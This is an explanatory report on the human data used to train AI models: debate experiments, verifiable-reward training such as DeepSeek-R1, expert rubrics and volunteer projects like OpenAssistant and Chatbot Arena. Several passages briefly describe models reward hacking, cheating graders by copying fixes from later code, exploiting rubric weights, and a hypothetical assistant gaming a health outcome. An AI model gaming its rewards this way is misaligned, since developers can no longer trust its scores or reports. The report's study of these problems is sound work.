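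People who can't check a model's claims may believe them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them the model was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong but gave no advantage overall. In a second study, people searched the web to check GPT-4's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

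Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people talking to a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, those who talked to the model longer were less likely to be right. People may have done well by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

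### Debates between models

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that the side defending the truth can expose the other's mistakes, so the judge needs less knowledge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates about disputed factual claims, such as those about COVID-19, raised judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while talking to a single model that argued for one answer lowered it by 1.3%. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with a debate, compared with 78.5% for language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

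The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns per side. The human judges, recruited through Prolific, had no expertise in the subject, and about half began with a false belief about it.

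| Help given to human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate raised the number of correct answers from 38 to 53 among 92 judges. The improvement was statistically significant, but the starting score was below the 50% expected from guessing. With so few judges, the standard error is about 5 points, so the final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Discussing the debate in a group afterwards produced no further improvement.

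Debate did not reliably help model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 was far more accurate without debate than people were with it, so a group that only wants correct answers on subjects models know well would do better to ask a model. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can safely trust the model's answer, and earlier results for those cases are also mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could consult a text hidden from the judge, but without that advantage it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate did best, though all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

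Non-experts could still do some of the experts' work if researchers knew which non-expert judgements to trust. Across Carro and colleagues' debate and discussion groups, 61% of judgements after the debate were correct. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. With 1,000 items, researchers who accepted these judgements and sent the rest to experts would need 276 fewer expert judgements and would accept about 69 errors.

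## Experiments with automatic checks and expert-written rubrics

A simple program can judge an arithmetic answer by comparing it with the correct one, without an expert or a model. Software tests can check code in much the same way. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses such checks in place of RLHF's reward model. Running a check takes almost no effort, but somebody first has to supply the problem and either its answer or its tests.

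### Learning from right and wrong answers

Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times, with 408, 398, 418 and 391. A program gives the first answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If two of the four answers were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −1, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when it is rare.

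If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing, so a problem is useful only if the model solves it sometimes but not always. With 16 answers per group, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time gets every answer wrong in 72% of groups, and one that solves it 95% of the time gets every answer right in 44%. At a success rate of 50%, nearly every group contains both right and wrong answers.

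### What DeepSeek-R1 needed from people

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train a model that had previously learned only from web pages and e-books. They used automatic checks alone, without any demonstrations. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored well above the average human entrant on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school pupils. Its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

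*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, reports that R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step. Over 10,400 steps, that made about 5.3 million answers. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need about 14,800 hours to compare them with an answer key.

The team still relied on work that people had already done. The questions for the R1 models included mathematics exam and competition problems, programming contest problems, and multiple-choice science questions, about 80,000 in all. The web pages used to train the starting model contained a lot of mathematics and code. Some also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so a little of OpenAI's human feedback may have reached DeepSeek indirectly.

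R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the team trained a second model, R1, with more help from people. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model produced more examples like these, and people checked the results. After a round of training with automatic checks, the team fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning answers that an earlier version of R1 had written and a program or another model had marked correct. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation, and annotators checked the reasoning that a model had added to these examples. A final round of training combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

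| Stage | Mathematics competition | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, automatic checks only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on the rewritten examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| After training with automatic checks | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

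A few thousand examples in a style set by annotators thus account for most of R1's lead over R1-Zero in following instructions. They did not improve its mathematics, which was much worse than R1-Zero's until the model trained with automatic checks again. The last jump on Arena-Hard is less impressive than it looks, because R1 had been trained to score well with that kind of judge. Its helpfulness reward model learned from comparisons that another DeepSeek model had made using Arena-Hard's own judging prompt.

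Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends less on large-scale annotation than on hard questions, a reliable check and enough computing power. Their results support this for subjects with checkable answers. They left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically, and still used human annotation for tasks such as writing. They also used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

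### The work behind an automatic check

In programming, people may already have done much of this work for other reasons. DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems whose official tests were not public, and had a model write programs that generated new ones. It then used contestants' old submissions to filter the tests. It discarded tests that correct submissions failed, and from the rest kept those that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

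*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a similar method for software repair. It starts with about 450,000 changes that programmers made to public projects. A change becomes a training task only if at least one test fails before it and passes afterwards, and no working test breaks. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the changes. Nobody had to hire the programmers, but few other professions publish both their mistakes and an automatic way to check the corrections. A hospital that wanted the same for treatment plans would have to pay doctors to write the cases and decide what counts as a correct plan.

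Training a model on tasks that involve several actions also requires an environment for it to practise in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a booking website. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or buy such environments. The prices below come from those interviews and from Kourabi and Patel.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
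| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000, according to one interviewee |
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A contract with a vendor | $300,000 to $500,000 in one account, more than $1 million a quarter in another |
| Sole use of an environment or task | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

A group could spend an entire $200,000 grant on ten website copies, or on 100 to 1,000 tasks. DeepSeek used about 80,000 questions, though most were much simpler than these tasks.

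Reusing tasks makes these prices more reasonable. If a task costs $1,000 and the model attempts it 16 times, each graded attempt costs $62.50, almost the same as a specialist's comparison in the earlier example of 10,000 labels. If the model returns to the task four more times, for 16 attempts each time, the cost per attempt falls to $12.50. A developer can also use the same task to train its next model.

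However, tasks become less useful as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A task that no model solves may be impossible, and the buyer can't tell unless another annotator solves it without seeing the answer. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time. Writing tasks in this range of difficulty takes people who know both the subject and the model's weaknesses.

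Graders also have to withstand cheating. A model asked to repair a program may find a later version of the code that already contains the repair. It can then pass the tests by copying the repair, but it learns only where to find the answer. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such cheating as the most important sign of quality, and one founder described many rounds of revision to achieve it.

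Another founder told them that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and controlling quality is hard. This conflicts with the claim by Mercor's chief executive that developers want several times more expert work than his company can supply. Both could be right if experts are plentiful but few can write sound tasks without close supervision. The interviewees also serve customers who can pay well, so their experience doesn't show that a university would find experts as easily.

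### Who can afford it

Like Mercor, environment vendors depend on a few very large customers. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites. At $20,000 each, 200 copies would cost $4 million.

Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that the company spends tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors for coding and computer use. Even the lower figure is more than any university group could afford. Neither figure establishes what Anthropic paid, because the first was a plan and the second is an outsider's estimate for part of the market.

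Smaller developers have some alternatives. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that the company Prime Intellect runs an open collection of environments for them and sells the computing power needed to use it. An open collection helps only if someone has already built an environment for a task similar to the developer's own. For mathematics, developers often need only problems and answers, not an environment.

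Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, make a more optimistic case. Their team at Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and tax information, started from a free Chinese model and improved it for legal, tax and journalistic work. They put the final training run at under $450,000 and argue that many institutions could do the same. They estimate the total cost at about $40 million, including staff, experiments, vendors and payments to experts. Most of that went into research and software that the company can reuse, so a second model should cost much less. Still, $40 million would fund 200 grants of $200,000, and a legal publisher has easier access to lawyers than most groups.

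### Turning an expert's standards into a reward

Most professional work has no single correct answer. An expert can instead write a rubric and give each criterion a weight. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight:

reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever without giving the child's age, and a doctor writes the five criteria below.

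| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help at once if the baby is under three months old | 10 | Met | Not met |
| Lists warning signs in older children | 8 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to find the right dose of medicine | 6 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that most fevers in older children are not dangerous | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Met | Met |

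Both answers earn 20 of 30 points, a reward of 0.67, so training treats them as equally good. The doctor would rate answer B lower, because it leaves out the advice that could save a baby's life. One remedy is to remove the criterion for that advice from the total and subtract 1 from the reward of any answer that fails it. Answer A then earns 10/20, or 0.5, and answer B earns 20/20 − 1, or 0. The doctor's medical knowledge was enough to write the criteria, but setting the weights also required thinking about how a model might exploit them.

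Once the rubric exists, the software can grade thousands of answers to the question, including answers from future models. The doctor doesn't have to come back every week, as they would for on-policy comparisons. The grades still depend on a judge model, which may favour long answers or misread a criterion.

### An experiment with expert rubrics

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a model with such rewards in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. They work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that expert rubrics work.

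Experts wrote 1,000 requests for tasks such as business writing and scheduling. For each request, an expert also wrote a reference answer and 10 to 40 criteria, and a second expert reviewed them. Writers first had to restate what the user wanted, because a careless rubric might miss it. For example, if someone summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish, such a rubric might reward lists of beginners' vocabulary.

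The writers also tested each criterion on a judge model. They graded an answer by hand and checked that the judge's verdict matched theirs, then edited the answer to reverse the correct verdict and checked again. One criterion told the model to avoid alliteration in a poem, and the judge flagged the words "his heart". The writer had to define alliteration more precisely to get correct verdicts. A group could copy this procedure at little expense, though it still takes the expert's time.

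Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on about 900 of the requests, weighting every criterion equally. The table shows its scores before and after training.

| Test | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met on requests held back from training | 57.9% | 73.4% | 15.5 |
| AdvancedIF, a test of following instructions written at Meta | 28.2% | 36.6% | 8.4 |
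| MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations | 41.1% | 51.2% | 10.1 |

The gains on the two outside tests are more convincing than the gain on Surge's own requests, because other people wrote those tests. On Surge's requests, the trained model came within half a point of a Qwen3 model about 60 times as large. But only the small model had been trained on requests by the same writers, so the close scores don't show that the two are equally capable.

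Mehta and colleagues also compare the 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF with a 6.7-point gain in an earlier project that used model-written rubrics. They warn that the comparison is "suggestive rather than controlled", because the starting models and training methods differed. All their own figures for Qwen3 4B come from a single training run, so another run might have given noticeably different numbers. A fairer test would be to train the same model on the same requests, once with expert rubrics and once with model-written ones. The experiment shows that a modest number of expert rubrics can improve a small model, but without such a test it is unclear how much of the improvement required experts.

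Writing a thousand rubrics is still a large project. If each request took four hours of expert time, including the answer, criteria and review, the set would take 4,000 hours, nearly as many as the 10,000 comparisons in the earlier example. At $143 an hour with overhead, it would cost $572,000. A hospital might be able to afford 100 requests, at about $57,000, but nobody has shown that 100 would be enough.

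### Finding people who can write rubrics

*Xpertbench* (2026) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, recruited experts to write a test for AI models. The project collected 1,346 tasks in fields such as finance, law, education and medicine. ByteDance found the experts through direct applications, referrals and outside vendors, and required them to have at least three years of practical experience. Together, the experts held 163 medical licences and 183 legal qualifications.

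Candidates first took an exam in their field. They then did a trial task using the real project's instructions. At least one senior annotator reviewed their work and could reject it or send it back. OpenAI screened its contractors for InstructGPT in a similar way.

ByteDance accepted at most three tasks from each expert to keep them varied, so collecting 1,346 tasks takes at least 449 people. A group that wants its data to cover a whole profession therefore can't rely on two or three specialists, however many hours they have.

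Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each rubric, usually with 15 to 40 criteria. The experts then revised the draft and weighted each criterion from 1 to 10. A second expert reviewed every rubric, and senior experts checked about 30% of the tasks again. Having a model write the draft saves time, but experts who edit it may improve it very little, as happened in He and colleagues' experiment. ByteDance partly avoided this problem by having experts write a reference answer before the model drafted the rubric.

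### Learning from experience instead

Some researchers expect all kinds of human data to become much less important. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that future systems will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience, meaning the data a system generates by acting and observing the results. Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning, and David Silver led work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for playing Go and other board games.

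They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge that systems can extract from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, 2025). Further progress therefore needs a source of data that improves as the system does. They argue that a system's own experience can be that source, because a stronger system attempts harder tasks and meets new situations. They predict that experience will eventually "dwarf the scale of human data" (TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025).

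Silver now also has a financial interest in the idea. *Learning from experience* (2026) reports that he left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion to pursue it.

R1-Zero supports part of the argument, since it learned from its own attempts and far surpassed its starting model. But someone still had to choose the questions and supply the answers. A program can play millions of games of Go without a person judging them because the rules determine who won, but no rule determines whether a legal letter served the client well.

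A system that learns from experience can use many results that don't require an annotator. A fitness assistant could learn from its users' heart rates, and a sales assistant from completed orders. Somebody must still decide that these are the right results to pursue, and notice when the system reaches them in the wrong way. An assistant that lowered heart rates by advising people never to exert themselves would score well until a doctor reviewed its advice. Some results, such as the outcome of a treatment after ten years, also arrive too late or are too expensive to collect. Learning from experience therefore requires much less expert work than RLHF, but experts are still needed for the decisions that are hardest to hand to someone less qualified.

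### Fewer hours per model, more experts overall

Automatic checks and rubrics reduce the hours of human work per graded answer. Whether they reduce the total demand for experts depends on how developers use the time saved.

Suppose a developer trains five successive models in one subject. Collecting 10,000 new comparisons for each model takes about 20,850 hours of judgement in total. Using 1,000 rubrics, reused for all five models, takes 4,000 hours, or 800 per model. If the shorter time persuades the developer to cover ten subjects instead of one, the total rises to 40,000 hours, nearly twice what the comparisons required, and the developer has to recruit ten kinds of expert. The total is higher still if the models become too capable for the rubrics and the developer has to replace them.

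So far, developers seem to be expanding in this way. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe growing demand for office tasks and longer projects, and Kourabi and Patel report that developers want to cover more subjects, with more tasks in each. They add that people still write most rubrics, although some companies are trying to have models do it. These accounts and the rapid growth of Mercor and Handshake suggest that total demand for expert work has risen. It is unclear by how much, because vendors' revenue depends on prices as well as hours.

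A small group needs fewer expert hours to train one model, and in mathematics or programming it may need no expert work beyond what others have published. But in medicine or law it still has to compete with the largest developers for people to write cases and criteria.

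## Records of volunteer and shared data collection

A group that can't afford annotators can recruit volunteers. OpenAssistant tried this in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, when hardly anyone outside the large companies had the human data to train a similar model. In Super Data Science Podcast's *OpenAssistant* (2023), the project's co-founder Yannic Kilcher recalls that it set out to copy ChatGPT by following Ouyang and colleagues' paper on InstructGPT. The organisers built a website where anyone could write and judge conversations, rather than hiring contractors.

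### Building conversations in small steps

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes conversations that volunteers built as trees, in which each message can have more than one answer. For example, one volunteer might ask for ideas for a first date at the beach, and two others, each playing the assistant, might write replies. A fourth might continue from one of the replies by asking what to do if it rains, and someone else might rank the two replies. The paper reports that the software aimed for about nine messages per tree and asked three volunteers to review each reply and three to rank each set of replies.

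The volunteers' replies are demonstrations and their rankings provide comparisons, so one website collected both kinds of data that Ouyang and colleagues had bought. Because each volunteer did one small task at a time, little work was lost when someone left.

The software merged the rankings by counting votes for each pair of replies. If two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, then A and B each beat C by three votes to none, and A beats B by two to one. The merged order is A, B, C. When the results formed a circle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the software ignored the weakest of the three results.

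Volunteers earned points for each task and competed on public leaderboards. They earned more for writing a reply as the assistant than for asking an opening question, though many of the points for a reply came later, if other volunteers accepted it and ranked it highly. Volunteers lost points for spam. Moderators had a separate leaderboard, the Trollboard, which listed the users with the most complaints against them.

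The rules also forbade copying from ChatGPT. The organisers banned people who did it and deleted messages containing phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues accept that these measures can't have caught every case. Unpaid annotators have less reason to cheat than paid ones, though some may have cheated for the points.

### What the volunteers produced

More than 13,500 people took part and completed over 625,000 tasks, or about 46 each. If we assume that a task took three minutes on average, they worked for about 31,250 hours. At $20 an hour, that would have cost about $625,000 in wages.

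Kilcher (2023) announced the release in April 2023 in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, counting over 600,000 "human-generated data points". Roughly three-quarters of these were probably ratings, since the dataset contained 461,292 ratings and 152,867 messages written by people, about 614,000 in total. The table compares this release with the final one, OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*.

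| | April 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, including some written by models | 161,443 | 208,584 |
| Trees started | 66,497 | 70,642 |
| Trees finished | 10,968 | 13,854 |

Most of OpenAssistant's conversation trees never got past the first message. So many people wanted to write opening questions that the organisers chose by lottery which ones to continue, and in April 52,159 were still waiting. OpenAssistant could not assign people to the most needed work, as an employer can, so it could only offer more points for it, although many volunteers said they enjoyed writing the assistant's replies most.

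Reviewers and moderators rejected 19,296 messages in the final release, or about 9%, which would be an acceptance rate of 91% in the cost formula, higher than the 80% in the earlier example. But the reviewers were volunteers too, and nobody tested their knowledge. The guidelines told them to look up facts and to skip any reply they could not judge. For medical or legal questions, the person playing the assistant had to warn the user to consult a professional. These rules are sensible for amateurs, but following them doesn't mean a doctor has checked a volunteer's answer about a child's fever. Nobody paid specialists to answer the same questions, so the project can't show how much better their answers would have been.

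### Who volunteered

Kilcher and colleagues surveyed 270 volunteers through the project's chat server. The volunteers' median age was 26, and 89% identified as male. Their education levels and reasons for helping varied. About 40% had never contributed to an open-source project before. About 62% found the tasks enjoyable and 41% found them repetitive, but over 95% were glad to have taken part.

The survey covers only about 2% of the volunteers, and active, satisfied people were more likely to see it and answer. It is therefore better evidence about the project's core contributors than about people who tried one task and left. But the core contributors matter most for the data. This small group supplied a large share of it, so their tastes have more influence on any model trained on it.

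The mix of languages in the final release shows how much volunteering depends on publicity. English has the most messages, with 85,115. Spanish is second with 47,513, partly because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning promoted the project. Esperanto has 1,405 messages and Hindi only 14. Unlike a company, which would advertise for Hindi speakers and pay them, a volunteer project has to find someone they already follow to promote it.

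### What training on the data gained

Kilcher and colleagues fine-tuned several models and report consistent improvements over the originals on standard language tests. Falcon 40B's average score rose from 72.3 to 74.0, but Pythia 12B's stayed at 60.3.

RLHF with the volunteers' rankings helped less than Ouyang and colleagues' experience had suggested. The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model before and after RLHF, and for ChatGPT.

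| Test | Fine-tuned only | After RLHF | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard language tests (average) | 68.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Rating from a model judge | 979 | 1,068 | 1,110 |
| OpenAI's collection of tests | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Programming problems | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

One likely reason is that the volunteers ranked each other's answers instead of the model's, so the comparisons were not on-policy. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this too, and planned to collect rankings of their own model's answers. This mismatch may also help explain why the OpenAssistant reward model did poorly on Meta's test for Llama 2.

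On-policy data is harder for volunteers to supply than demonstrations. The volunteers have to be available when the model is ready, and the project has to run the model so they can judge its outputs.

### Why it ended

The dataset grew by about 1,900 messages a day in the twelve weeks before the April release, and by about 230 a day between April and November. Kilcher said in the podcast that the early months were "a really special time" and that interest had since waned.

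Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed* summarises the video in which Kilcher announced the end of the project on 24 October 2023. The organisers considered the project a success because other teams had used the data, but they could no longer justify the effort of running the website and the moderation team. A GitHub user whose role in the project is unclear wrote that many contributors had lost interest after doing a great deal of work. That loss of interest would make the effort harder to justify, since a website takes almost as much work to run for a few visitors as for many.

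Using volunteers saved the project wages, but it still had fixed costs, which it covered with donated work and equipment. The Decoder reported at launch that the project had a team of more than 20 developers and data and security experts, as well as people who moderated the site and wrote documentation. Redmond AI donated computing for training, Stability AI and Hugging Face donated computing to run the models, and LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, gave legal help.

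LAION took the online demonstration down but still offers the models and three datasets. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* includes a program that downloads the April 2023 release for training, and Ai2 used some of the conversations in Tülu 3. A short volunteer effort can therefore be useful to others for years if it publishes the data it collects, but it is less useful to a group that needs new comparisons every few weeks.

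### Votes in return for free access

People may keep contributing if they get something out of each visit. On Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project, a visitor types any question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In return for free use of the models, the visitor gives the operators a preference comparison. The operators turn the votes into a public ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula.

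Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these votes in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, covering 243 models from 42 developers. At the price per comparison implied by Lambert's estimate for Llama 2, two million comparisons would cost between $8.5 million and $14.1 million. However, each vote compares two models, so the average is about 16,500 votes per model, close to the 10,000 comparisons in the earlier example.

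Visitors ask what they like, which makes the questions realistic but leaves gaps in the subjects covered. Many visitors are software developers, and mathematics problems and puzzles are common. One public sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. Many questions are also repeated. Singh and colleagues removed a fifth of about 197,000 questions sent to Cohere's models because they were duplicates or near-duplicates.

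The Arena also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, which is too short for most contracts or a full set of hospital notes. Even without that limit, few visitors would spend an hour checking a long answer without pay, and the operators couldn't tell whether a vote on a diagnosis came from a doctor. The range of visitors did widen over time, though, as the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

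WildChat is a dataset of more than a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. The users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. The dataset shows what people ask and how they respond, but ChatGPT wrote the answers, so a group that trains a model on them is copying ChatGPT. The questions are still useful to a group that lacks realistic prompts.

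### Who received the Arena's data

A large pool of free judgements doesn't necessarily help small groups most. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the Arena's data by counting how often that developer's models took part.

| Developers | Estimated share of the data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All developers of closed models, including these two | 61.4% |
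| 83 models with downloadable weights | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Academic and non-profit laboratories such as Ai2, Stanford and Berkeley together received less than 1%. Some of this gap is to be expected, because visitors want to try the best-known models and large companies release more of them. But the operators also chose how often each model appeared. OpenAI's and Google's models appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, while models from Reka, a small company, never appeared in more than 3.3%.

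Developers also differed in their access to the data. A developer that runs its own model for the Arena sees every question sent to that model. One that relies on another company to run its model often has only the public data, or can ask for 20% of the data involving its model. Universities are more likely to rely on another company, so they may get a fifth as many questions for the same number of votes.

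The dispute that followed was mainly about private testing. Some developers could enter several versions of a model under false names, look at the scores and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues found 27 such versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and none from academic laboratories. Developers also collect more questions with each extra version. When Cohere, the AI company where many of these researchers work, increased its private versions from one to three, its share of the questions collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

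The effect on scores is harder to measure. In one test, Cohere entered two identical copies of a model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the 17-point gap. If a developer entered 27 identical copies with the same margin of error and published only the best score, it would gain about 20 points on average. On the Arena's scale, which resembles chess ratings, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes.

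Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains by letting the versions differ in quality, but their figures conflict. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. A developer that picks the better of two different models is also publishing one that visitors actually prefer. Companies similarly test products on customers, so the stronger complaint is that only some developers knew they could test several versions.

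The Arena's operators rejected the criticism, saying that any developer could submit more models and that one developer testing more often didn't make the system unfair to the others. Singh and colleagues also have an interest, because Cohere's models compete on the Arena. They noticed the imbalance when one of those models seemed to appear less often than it should. They recommend a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores.

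In 2025 the operators turned the Arena into a company. Visitors still get free access, so they may not mind, but people who vote to support open research might. OpenAssistant could promise its volunteers that everyone would receive the same data, a promise that is hard for a business serving AI developers to make.

The data is worth having. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of about 166,000 examples, counting any repeats. They compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on difficult Arena questions, using GPT-4o as the judge.

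| Share of training examples from the Arena | Wins on Arena questions | Score on a general knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

About 50,000 Arena examples produced most of the gain, but knowledge of other subjects didn't improve. A group building a general chatbot would benefit greatly from this free data. A hospital would benefit much less, because its patients' questions have little in common with what Arena visitors ask.

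### Donated chats

A project can ask people to share the conversations they already have with chatbots, instead of attracting them to a new website. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a Chrome extension for this purpose. After a user agrees to the terms, the extension records chats on several sites, including ChatGPT, and shows a banner while recording. The chats stay on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can delete or rate them. A server then removes names, addresses and phone numbers, and the researchers publish the rest.

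Don-Yehiya and colleagues' extension takes almost no effort to use, but it produces few judgements because ratings are optional. In a trial with ten people, half used the extension's window to rate or delete a conversation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe the number of users as "not large". A difficult set-up is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since participants rated the installation 4.8 out of 5 on average.

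The ShareLM collection combines the extension's recordings with earlier datasets, including WildChat, Chatbot Arena and the conversations of PRISM's paid participants. WildChat alone accounts for over a million of the collection's more than 2.3 million conversations, so the total doesn't show how many people donate their chats.

Donation tools also depend on the companies whose sites they record. An earlier extension, ShareGPT, collected more than 400,000 conversations with ChatGPT, but only 90,000 were public when its data-sharing service closed. Another platform, Collective Cognition, is no longer active either.

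| Project | What people give | What they get in return | Size | What it is poorly suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Questions, answers, ratings and rankings | Points and a shared dataset | Over 13,500 people, 208,584 messages | Answers that need a specialist |
| Chatbot Arena | Questions and votes | Free use of many models | About 2 million votes analysed | Long documents and chosen topics |
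| WildChat | Conversations | Free use of ChatGPT | Over 1 million conversations | Comparisons and private matters |
| ShareLM's extension | Conversations and some ratings | A shared dataset | Few users | Private or confidential work |

Much of the specialist work that small groups need is too private to share. ShareLM asks people in its terms not to share identifying details, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that nobody should assume the published text is fully anonymous. A lawyer who wants to help research still can't donate a conversation about a client's case. Removing the names may not be enough if the facts of the case identify the client.

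### Pooled robot demonstrations

Robotics laboratories pool data that their own staff and students collect. For DROID (2024), institutions on several continents set up the same type of robot arm with the same cameras, and their members recorded demonstrations in homes and offices as well as laboratories. Open X-Embodiment (2023) instead combined datasets that laboratories had already recorded with different robots.

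Laboratories that collect data together on identical equipment have to buy and assemble it at every site and give up some freedom to design their own experiments. Those that pool existing recordings have to reconcile the differences afterwards. One laboratory may have stored the angle of each joint and another the position of the gripper, with different recording rates and camera positions. Open X-Embodiment converted the recordings to a common file format and roughly matched their descriptions of movement, but left many other differences uncorrected.

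Laboratories with little data gained most from the pooled recordings. A model trained on them usually did better on these laboratories' robots than the method each had developed with its own data. Laboratories that already had large datasets saw no improvement from the same model, only from a much larger one. They may therefore have less reason to share their data, unless they can afford to train the larger model.

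People outside universities have also begun to contribute. In 2025 Hugging Face trained SmolVLA, a small model for controlling robots, on demonstrations that members of its online community had recorded with inexpensive robot arms and uploaded. The team had to rewrite unclear task descriptions and standardize camera names, much as OpenAssistant had needed moderators.

Groups that need expert judgements could pool people in a similar way. If twenty hospitals each offered one specialist for three hours a week, together they would have the twenty specialists in the earlier example. The hospitals would first have to agree on what counts as a good answer, which may be harder than agreeing on a robot arm.
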